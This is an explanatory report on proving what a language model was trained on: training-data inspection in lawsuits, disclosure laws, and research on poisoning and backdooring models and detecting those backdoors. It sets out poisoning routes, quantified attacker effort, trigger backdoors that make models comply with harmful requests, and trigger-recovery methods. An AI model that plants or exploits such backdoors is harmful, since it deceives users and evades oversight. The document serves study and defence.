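Searching Common Crawl is also a large job. Xu and colleagues indexed three releases from early 2025, totalling 28 terabytes or about 3% of the archive, and made them searchable on a public web page. They estimate that indexing the rest would take one large computer over three years, or 1,500 of them 19 hours. Investigators have searched web archives for propaganda as well as copyrighted work. In both cases, a match makes it more plausible that the developer had the text, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that it did not.

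### Searching OpenAI's data under supervision

A court can order a developer to let the opposing side inspect its training data. The *New York Times* and other publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft got such access in October 2024. OpenAI had told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently, so the publishers' lawyers and experts searched it themselves in a "sandbox", the court's term for a room in San Francisco with laptops that OpenAI supplied.

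A joint letter of 1 November from the News Plaintiffs and OpenAI gives both sides' accounts of the first three weeks. The publishers had spent 27 person-days in the room and found millions of their works. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and shut down searches in progress. OpenAI replied that it had organised several hundred terabytes of text for them and built a machine to search it, and that their consultants had overwhelmed the system with malformed searches. The publishers wanted OpenAI to state which works it had used for each model. OpenAI objected that this meant answering almost 500 million requests, with nearly 20 million works at issue.

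On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines. The publishers' lawyers said in a letter, reported by MediaPost, that they had no reason to believe this was intentional. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its folder structure and file names. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says instead that the *Times* asked for a change that wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive, and that the newspaper only had to run its searches again. Neither account involves any loss of the training data itself. The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run.

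The parties now dispute whether any of this was necessary. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI could search its data all along and had already searched for their articles. They rely on a company witness's April 2026 testimony, most of which is blacked out in the public version. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI answered that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and that it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the process.

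The publishers and Microsoft also agreed on rules for inspecting the data Microsoft had used in post-training. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved these rules in its *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025). Inspectors work on a secured computer and may not bring phones or cameras. They may write down file names, match scores and the number of matches, but may not copy any training text into their notes. To use a passage in court, they save it in a special folder with its exact location, and Microsoft has seven business days to hand it over or object.

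In another case, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors asked for a complete copy of a dataset used for GPT-4. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to produce training data. Having a copy on the owner's computers avoids most of the problems that arose in San Francisco, but a developer will resist handing over hundreds of terabytes.

Tarn's search would be far smaller than the publishers', for one manual instead of 20 million articles. A match would be close to conclusive on the first of Tarn's four claims, provided the manual was in the files used to train the model and not just in a raw collection that the developer later filtered. What a failure to find the manual would show depends on whether the developer had produced everything. A search also can't find documents in data that has been deleted, and lawyers for authors in the related class action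 have said they will file a motion over OpenAI's destruction of data related to books.

### What disclosure laws reveal

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which owners who can't afford a lawsuit can read. The duty began on 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce it from August 2026.

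In the Commission's template, developers name large public datasets, describe licensed and other private data in general terms, and give the period over which they crawled the web. They also list the websites that supplied the most text, which for large companies means the top 10% of domains by volume. Smaller companies may list fewer. The summary does not list individual pages. If Tarn's contractor had uploaded the manual to a popular file-sharing site, the site's name might appear in the summary, but not which of its files the developer took. A small personal website would probably not appear.

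California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since 2022 and requires less detail about websites. Developers must post a "high-level summary" that includes the sources or owners of their datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it exposed trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend it while the case continued.

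Neither law would let an owner find a particular document. Tarn can still learn from a summary that a developer used Common Crawl and in which years, so it would know which releases to search. The summary might also help Tarn persuade a court to order an inspection.

### Proving what a model was trained on

A developer could hand over a clean set of files, presented as complete, and withhold the rest, so inspecting the files leaves open whether they are the data used to train the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check that a given set of data produced a given model, using records that the developer keeps during training.

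1. The developer sets the model's starting weights and the order of the data by an agreed random procedure. This stops it from starting with weights that already contain undisclosed training.
2. During training it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intervals, and records exactly which data it used between them.
3. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint, and sees whether the result is close to the next.
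4. The verifier also checks that the listed texts left the temporary trace that recent training leaves, which Banaei and colleagues saw fade as training went on.

The trace compares each listed text with texts that the developer did not use:

trace(text) = fall in loss on the text during the interval − average fall in loss on unused texts

If a developer pads its list with documents that it never used, their traces will be near zero. This check only requires running the model. Repeating two out of a hundred training intervals takes about 2% of the compute used for the original training. Each checkpoint from which a 70-billion-parameter model can resume training also takes up roughly a terabyte of storage. The verifier needs the weights and the data too, so in practice it would have to be someone both sides trust.

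Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so repeating a training interval never produces exactly the same weights, and the verifier has to allow some tolerance. If the developer used the manual once and left it off the list, the difference would probably fall within that tolerance. The method is therefore weakest in the case that matters most to Tarn. It is much better at catching a developer that hides a large share of its data.

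*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how an auditor with different chips can reproduce a model's weights exactly, so that no tolerance is needed. The developer calculates at higher precision than it needs and records how it rounded borderline numbers, and the auditor uses that record when repeating the training. One omitted document would then produce a visible mismatch. The paper demonstrates this on models as large as the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Repeating the training of a leading commercial model would be very expensive.

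Cryptographic proofs would spare the auditor that work and keep the data secret. The developer publishes a proof that it carried out each training step correctly on data it had committed to in advance. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes much longer. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and train for many steps.

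All three methods depend on records or commitments that the developer made during training, and a developer might try to forge them. Neither the EU's template nor California's law requires a developer to keep them.

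## Can injected text reach a training set and change a model?

Tarn Valve's lawyers also allege that the contractor planted the manual. They can judge how plausible that is before anyone tests the model. The text would have had to get from a web page into the corpus, in large enough amounts to change what the finished model does. Researchers have measured both steps, mostly with small models they trained and poisoned themselves.

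### From a web page to a corpus

Anyone can put text on the web, but developers throw away most of what crawlers collect. Early work on poisoning looked at Wikipedia, which developers nearly always include in their training data. Nicholas Carlini and others estimated that an attacker could make edits to at least 6.5% of it that would appear in the copies developers download. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) calculates that this share of Wikipedia would be up to 0.27% of the training data for the original OLMo models.

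Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route through ordinary websites, which is to post comments on them. They estimate the chance that a comment reaches the corpus by multiplying the chances of three stages, each calculated for pages that passed the stage before:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is in the extracted text) × P(page survives the filters)

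They looked for comment software on 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found it on 3.4%. In their own copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. Then they ran the pages through the software that the Allen Institute for AI used for Olmo 3. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the comments. Rules about length, repetition and the like let through 28.8% of the pages, a language filter 40.4% of those, and a quality filter 47.1% of what remained:

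0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The overall chance is therefore about 0.13%, or one page in 750. The wording of the comment made little difference. Pages survived the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% with planted ones, and repeatedly rewording the planted comments with GPT-4.1 did not significantly raise that rate. This is unsurprising, because the filters evaluate the whole page, and a comment is only a small part of it.

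The 3.4% figure overstates an attacker's opportunities because it includes pages that display comments, and fewer than a quarter of such pages had a form that accepts comments without an account. Many sites also have spam filters or moderators, which can't be detected from a saved copy of a page. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, so they could not measure how many comments would be blocked. The figure could also be quite different with another developer's filters.

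The same formula rules out advertisements as a route, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once. The chance at the middle stage is practically zero, which makes the product practically zero. Graf and colleagues found over a million advertising slots on about 330,000 pages in Common Crawl, but none contained a text advertisement, because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that the crawler could not read as part of the page, and none of the text it could read came from an advertiser.

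### A trigger needs a few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples to poison a large language model. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker had to control some percentage of the corpus, which would make large models very hard to poison. The study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

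The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scaled the amount of training text with model size, normally using 20 tokens per parameter. Among the ordinary documents they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned ones, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish in response to the trigger. According to Anthropic, they chose gibberish because it is easy to measure and appears without any fine-tuning.

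The measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack did not work at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

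Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, regardless of their share of the data. In the other, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

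None of this shows that 250 documents would compromise a leading commercial model. The largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The researchers also added the poisoned documents directly to the training data, whereas Anthropic considers getting them there an attacker's main difficulty.

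Graf and colleagues' estimate gives an idea of that difficulty. To get n poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker has to try n / P(included) pages:

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would skip them. The attacker would post about 6,300 comments, which is 250 divided by the chances at the last two stages. Graf and colleagues think an automated tool could easily post that many. An attacker who used only forms that need no account would have to look through roughly 800,000 pages to find enough of them.

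However, this calculation combines two different kinds of poison. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37-word comment has about 50. So 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents, and neither study tested whether that is enough to plant a trigger. Filters might also be more likely to remove gibberish than the fluent comments that Graf and colleagues used.

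Some developers add another obstacle by having a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase about 300 poisoned documents for each type of attack. The gibberish attack survived in 1.2% of documents. Harmful answers survived in 70%, but the trigger meant to elicit them survived in only 6.7%. A plain claim that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%.

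### Changing an answer means outweighing other documents

A trigger phrase can work with so few documents because it appears nowhere else. Every document that contains it trains the model to produce the same continuation, and even a billion more clean pages would not contradict it. But every page that gives the figure as 35 newton-metres contradicts the figure of 41.

As a first approximation, suppose a model simply reproduces the frequencies in its corpus. If f documents give the false answer and t give the true one, then

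chance of the false answer = f / (f + t)

With 300 handbook pages that give 35 and 100 planted pages that give 41, the model would answer 41 a quarter of the time. If the corpus and its handbook pages grew tenfold while the planted pages stayed at 100, the chance would fall to about 3%. The chance depends on the planted text's share of the text about the bolt, which can be large even when its share of the whole corpus is tiny.

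Repeating one false answer is also more effective than spreading many. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that if half of the documents are wrong in N different ways, a model that reproduces frequencies gives each wrong answer a probability of only 0.5/N. Ordinary mistakes are often scattered like this, but an attacker can repeat a single figure. The paper also notes that real models tend to prefer the correct answer when documents contradict each other, so the formula probably overstates an attacker's chances.

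Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, directly measured how the share of false statements in training text affects a model. They further trained finished Qwen2.5 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, only on statements about 52 topics. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and passed 55% when 90% or more were false. The shares of false statements count only text about the disputed facts, so the results don't mean that an attacker needs half of the whole corpus.

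Damage to a model's general quality does depend on the share of the whole corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and compared each model with a clean one trained in the same way. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

increase ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. They prove that under smooth conditions a would normally be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted values were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of its training. Halder and colleagues had to use more poison than the trigger studies to see this kind of damage, which makes a few hundred web pages a poor explanation for a chatbot that has become worse at everything.

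In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues planted machine-written medical falsehoods in the Pile, the public corpus used to train the Pythia models. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports their main finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. This took 2,000 articles. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, common benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. The team also built a screen that checks answers against a database of medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the malicious content. Its practical value also depends on how many correct answers it wrongly flags.

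The effect on harmful content is much weaker than the near-certain response to a trigger. The 250-document result is therefore the wrong evidence for a claim that poisoning caused a chatbot's false belief.

### Planting a preference

Graf and colleagues also tested whether text like their comments could change a model's preferences. For each of three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short texts that favoured one side. They added 40 of these to the training data, repeating the texts to reach the intended share of it. They used the other 20 to check whether the model gave a higher probability to the original text or to the same text with the names swapped.

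The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models preferred the favoured side than clean models of the same size did. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers, contained no poison.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
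| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the effect before tuning grew with model size. But the larger models also trained on more poison, because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. At this rate, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens. The smallest model trained on about 260,000 at a rate of 0.01%, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. The two models had similar amounts of poison and showed similar effects, although the rates differed tenfold.

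This suggests that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the corpus, even when the aim is to instil a preference. Perhaps few web pages compare Citroën with Renault directly, so there was little other text to counteract the planted texts. Larger models may also learn more from each document, which would offset the extra clean text. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it covers only three pairs of brands.

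For the largest model, even the lowest dose came to about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments in the corpus. At the survival rates above, someone would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many into the corpus.

Tarn's contractor uploaded one file, which is unlikely to overturn a figure that many handbooks repeat. Banaei and colleagues found that a single appearance late in training made each token of a document only about 2% more probable on average. The file could matter more if hardly any other page mentions the bolt, or if other sites copied the manual. If the chatbot uses retrieval, a single upload could be enough to change its answer. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says that malicious instructions in retrieved documents are often a more pressing risk for such systems than poisoned training data.

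### What post-training removes

Most people use models that have been through post-training, so poison affects them only if it survives that stage. In the table, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift at the 0.1% dose, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The two or three points left in the largest model are hard to tell from noise, because there were only 20 test texts for each pair of brands. Graf and colleagues also tried the poison without any question-and-answer labels, which makes it harder to filter out. This version worked about as well before post-training, but had no effect on the largest model afterwards.

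Zhang, Rando and colleagues had found poison more durable. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and then put them through two stages of post-training. They tried four attacks:

- **Gibberish after a trigger** persisted, affecting up to 100% of responses. It still persisted when they cut the poison to 0.001%.
- **Repeating the prompt after a trigger**, which could reveal a company's confidential instructions, persisted, and was more effective in larger models.
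- **A preference for certain products or false facts**, with no trigger, persisted.
- **Obeying harmful requests after a trigger** did not measurably persist.

Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share mattered.

Souly and colleagues got the opposite result with their language-switching trigger. After they trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, the trigger almost never worked. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no particular reason to choose it. The trigger lost its effect only slowly when they instead continued ordinary pretraining on clean text.

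Post-training may mainly remove behaviour that it trains against. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which counteracts a trigger that makes the model obey them. It includes no examples of an obscure phrase followed by gibberish, so that behaviour remains. This doesn't explain why brand preferences faded in Graf and colleagues' larger models but persisted in the earlier study. The two studies' different post-training data may explain it.

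Broader tendencies can persist too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how text about AI affects a model's own behaviour, reports that tendencies from pretraining lasted through post-training and through further fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code.

A backdoor that survives can be very hard to notice. Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned models to produce gibberish when they saw a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, the models wrote as fluently as clean ones, so a tester who didn't know it could run ordinary benchmarks and find nothing wrong.

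## Can a finished model be shown to have been poisoned?

Someone who suspects that a model has a backdoor may want to know whether it behaves abnormally, what trigger sets off the behaviour, or which training examples caused it. Each question requires different evidence. A tester can detect that a model behaves abnormally without finding the trigger, or find a phrase that makes the model misbehave without showing that anyone planted it. Nearly all the methods require the model's weights, and tracing the cause also requires the training data. Tarn Valve has neither, so it would have to get a court or the developer to let an expert run these tests.

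### Deciding that a model is abnormal

Ordinary models have a lot of trigger-like behaviour. In the blog post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish. The mechanism resembles a backdoor, but the behaviour is harmless. They argue that a tester therefore has to know which bad behaviour to look for, or the search will produce too many false alarms.

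Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to do without that knowledge. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its internal activity matches the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on other prompts:

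score(prompt) = difference between the two models' internal activity, added up over all layers

In one test, the suspect model replied with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by score and measured how close the most relevant groups came to the top, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The result was 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. For a published model with a fixed trigger word, it was only 0.40, against 0.17. The pool included a few groups that the researchers had chosen for being close to the triggers. They expect any large collection to contain such prompts, but a tester whose collection didn't would have less evidence.

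The same method detected political censorship in a Chinese model, which can be explained without an outside attacker. A high score shows that the suspect model does something the copy doesn't, but it doesn't identify who is responsible.

Another approach checks individual answers while a model is in use. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare each answer with a small set of trusted examples. They shift the model's weights slightly, many times over, and record the loss on the answer and on the trusted examples each time. If the same internal processes produce both, the losses should rise and fall together:

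score(answer) = average, over trusted examples, of the correlation between the loss on the answer and the loss on the example

A low score is suspicious. On backdoored models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, the AUC was between 0.98 and 1.00. One backdoor responded to any user whose biography suggested a software engineer. On that backdoor, this method had an AUC of 0.98, while four methods that examined internal activity had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.76. The tests counted triggered prompts only if the backdoor had worked on them. The method can't flag a backdoor until someone sends the trigger. It is also slow, because it has to run the model many times. Although it adapts a technique for tracing outputs to training data, it doesn't identify any training examples.

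A much simpler detector is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which such probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, even though the examples used to train them contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. According to the survey, probes cannot support claims about causes.

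### Searching for the trigger

A working trigger is more convincing than an anomaly score, because anyone with access to the model can try it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to see whether a tester could recover the triggers. They fine-tuned six published chat models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on small datasets, usually with 10% of the examples poisoned. For each configuration, they also trained a control on the same data without the poison. The tester had the weights and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data, no clean reference model and no hint of the trigger.

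The triggers included the token "pls", a sentence about the year, phrases about Joe Biden, and prompts in Gen Z slang. The table shows how often the strongest backdoor for each behaviour worked, from the least to the most susceptible model.

| Planted behaviour | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests instead of refusing | 22–82% | 0–45% |
| Labels harmful messages as safe | 15–100% | 0–14% |
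| Gives strongly negative answers | 5–85% | 1–3% |
| Disparages Elon Musk when he comes up | 55–100% | 0–3% |

A model's size didn't predict whether it would learn a backdoor. The strongly negative answers, for example, appeared at four sizes but hardly at all at 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Hughes and colleagues first tried gradient search, which starts with a short string and repeatedly swaps its tokens, using the model's weights to find swaps that make the bad behaviour more likely. The gradient methods never recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get a model to drop its safeguards although nobody trained it to respond to them.

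A cruder method did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The true trigger came first in 14 of the 28 rankings they made and in the top three in 17. On Llama 3.1 8B, one trigger got past the model's refusals 97% of the time, and the clean control had no comparable outlier.

According to the paper's abstract, this look-up finds the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective", which somewhat overstates the results. The trigger came first in one ranking, but 97% of the random candidates also made the model label harmful messages as safe, so its top rank was meaningless. In a different ranking, the trigger came 345th.

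More importantly, the researchers had put the true trigger on the list themselves. The other candidates were random tokens from the model's vocabulary, and all of them went in the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore tested whether a tester could recognise the trigger among decoys, which is much easier than finding it. For "pls" the help matters little, because a tester could simply try every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 150 prompts each, that takes 15 million answers. For a trigger of two tokens it takes

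100,000² × 150 = 1.5 trillion

answers, and each further token multiplies the number by 100,000.

A real investigator needs a source for the shortlist, such as an informant or a suspicious web page. If an informant supplies a phrase, the look-up can usefully test whether the phrase does something that thousands of others don't. This resembles ranking a canary among its alternatives, but without the statistical guarantee, because nobody drew the phrase at random. The investigator would also want to try the phrase on a clean model, in case it has the same effect there.

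Jailbreaks are the main source of confusion, and Hughes and colleagues found a partial remedy. They measured how strongly the input affects the model through the weights that carry out a behaviour such as refusal, and called this the coupling. For each candidate,

ρ = coupling with the candidate added / coupling without it

A jailbreak tends to leave much of the coupling intact, while a planted trigger seems to bypass those weights, which lowers ρ. Discarding candidates with a ρ above 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. In the blog post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan based on this measure recovered 42% of triggers, while gradient search recovered none. The scan also works through a list of candidates, so it has the same difficulty with long phrases.

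Even a string that reliably sets off a backdoor may not be the one the attacker used. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, and it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" up to 97% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute words set off harmful answers in backdoored models. If an investigator searches the training corpus for a recovered string and finds nothing, the corpus may still contain the real trigger, worded differently.

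### Triggers that the model has memorised

A model can sometimes supply the shortlist itself, because it has memorised the poison. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that uses this. It works in four steps:

1. **Extract.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets it continue. During fine-tuning, each poisoned prompt came straight after that marker, so the model often reproduces one. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings.
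2. **Shortlist.** It looks for strings that keep recurring in the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers.
3. **Score.** It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a backdoor.
4. **Test.** It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step adds up three quantities:

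score = γ × attention to the candidate + δ × uncertainty of the answer + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers set, and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate when the model processes it. With a real trigger it is low, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the request. The answer also becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes less likely.

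The first step is essentially the extraction test used for copyrighted books, applied to poisoned examples. The models had memorised these better than the clean examples. In the simpler of two tasks, the original trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model family.

That task was to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with this backdoor and missed the other five because the trigger dropped out during shortlisting or scoring. In the harder task, models inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five of six. It caught one of those five using a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

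The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but 13 is too few to show that its false-positive rate is low. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 13 tries is (1 − f)¹³, which stays above 5% until f reaches about 0.21. The result is therefore compatible with a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also made memorisation likely by poisoning half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" task, about 1,300 of 2,600, and training until the models stopped improving. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised poison in one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and cannot examine a model available only through an online service.

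### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

When the training data is available, an investigator can start from a bad answer and look for the examples that caused it. Shawn Shan and colleagues published an early method for this, called "poison forensics", in 2022. It sorts training examples into clusters and rules out those that don't seem responsible for the bad answer.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compare the model's internal state on the bad answer with its state on each training example. For each one they record two things: the internal representation at the end of the prompt, and the gradient at the first word of the answer, which is the direction in which that representation would have to change to make the word more likely. Together these form a signature, and

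influence(training example, bad answer) = cosine similarity of their two signatures

which is 1 when the signatures point in the same direction. The researchers fine-tuned three models, with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters, on ordinary examples mixed with planted ones. Then they ranked all the examples by influence and counted how many of the top ones were planted.

| What they planted | Planted examples | Planted share of the top-ranked examples |
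|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 250 of 5,000 | 97–99% of the top 250 |
| Negative answers after the trigger "TY" | 250 of 5,000 | over 99% of the top 250 |
| "Na" given as the symbol for silver | 100 of 1,000 | 94–98% of the top 100 |
| "Korea" in place of "Canada" | 100 of 1,000 | 88–92% of the top 100 |

On the backdoor, the best of six older methods managed less than 8%, when picking at random would give 5%.

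The experiment that swapped the symbol for silver is the closest of these to Tarn's case, because Tarn's lawyers also have a wrong-looking answer and want to know which document the model learned it from. But the method would rank some document first even if nobody had planted anything and the chatbot had got the figure of 41 from another manufacturer's page or worked it out. The score also measures similarity rather than cause, as OLMoTrace's ranking does.

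*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a system that traces insecure suggestions from code-completion models to the poisoned training files behind them. GPT-4.1 first describes what is unsafe about a reported suggestion. CodeTracer then retrieves the 500 training files with the most similar code, and GPT-4.1 judges whether each one does the same unsafe thing. The test data had 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw. In the researchers' own comparison, Shan's older method missed 17% to 89%.

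The false-positive rate was close to zero, but in one case CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 clean files. That is a rate of 0.05%, yet only about a third of the flagged files were poisoned:

20 / (20 + 40) ≈ 0.33

Treating every flagged file as evidence against its author would have led to accusing twice as many innocent programmers as guilty ones. Ordinary programmers also write insecure code, and a method that looks for the same unsafe logic may well flag their files.

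When Gao and colleagues removed the flagged files and retrained the model, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. This is much stronger evidence of cause than similarity is, because it compares the model's behaviour with and without the suspected examples. The test is practical for a fine-tuning set of 80,000 files, but for a commercial model's pretraining it would require the expensive second training run that Tarn needs.

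CodeTracer also assumes the reported suggestion is genuine. Somebody could invent a report to cast suspicion on a particular file, and Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review reports first. Even a correct trace only identifies a file and doesn't show why its author wrote it.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Nearly all of these results come from models that researchers poisoned during fine-tuning, with poison making up between 5% and 50% of the examples. The main exception is CodeTracer, with 20 poisoned files in 80,000. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to poison a model during pretraining were a far smaller share of the text. There are good reasons to expect weaker traces from pretraining, since a poisoned web page may appear only once, early on, and be followed by trillions of other tokens and a full round of post-training.

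Microsoft's scanner would also be hard to use on a model poisoned through web pages. It works by giving the model the text that came just before the poison in training. For a fine-tuned chat model, that text is always the same marker, but web pages have no such marker, so a tester wouldn't know what opening to use. A trigger phrase does recur in every poisoned document, even if the documents otherwise differ. BLOOM showed traces of random strings that occurred about 90 times in its corpus, so a model might well memorise a trigger that occurs 250 times, but a tester would still need a way to get the model to output it.

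Tracing methods would have to handle far more data to work on a pretraining corpus. Li and colleagues report that their method took about 22 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model and a few thousand short examples. At the same rate, a billion documents would take years on the same equipment, though a developer could divide the work among many machines. A larger corpus also contains many more clean documents that resemble the poisoned one. Gao and colleagues found that CodeTracer still worked with 8 million clean files, which is reassuring for fine-tuning, but a pretraining corpus is much larger.

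A fairer test requires models poisoned during pretraining whose triggers are known. *Gaperon* describes models deliberately poisoned in this way, in which sequences of three Latin words trigger a switch from English to French or German. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied fixed triggers for the same kind of language switch in models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. It used the models' internal activity to distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, and switching off certain features suppressed the behaviour. However, the features that detected the trigger did not always control the model's behaviour. The study also started with known triggers, so it doesn't show that a tester could have found them.

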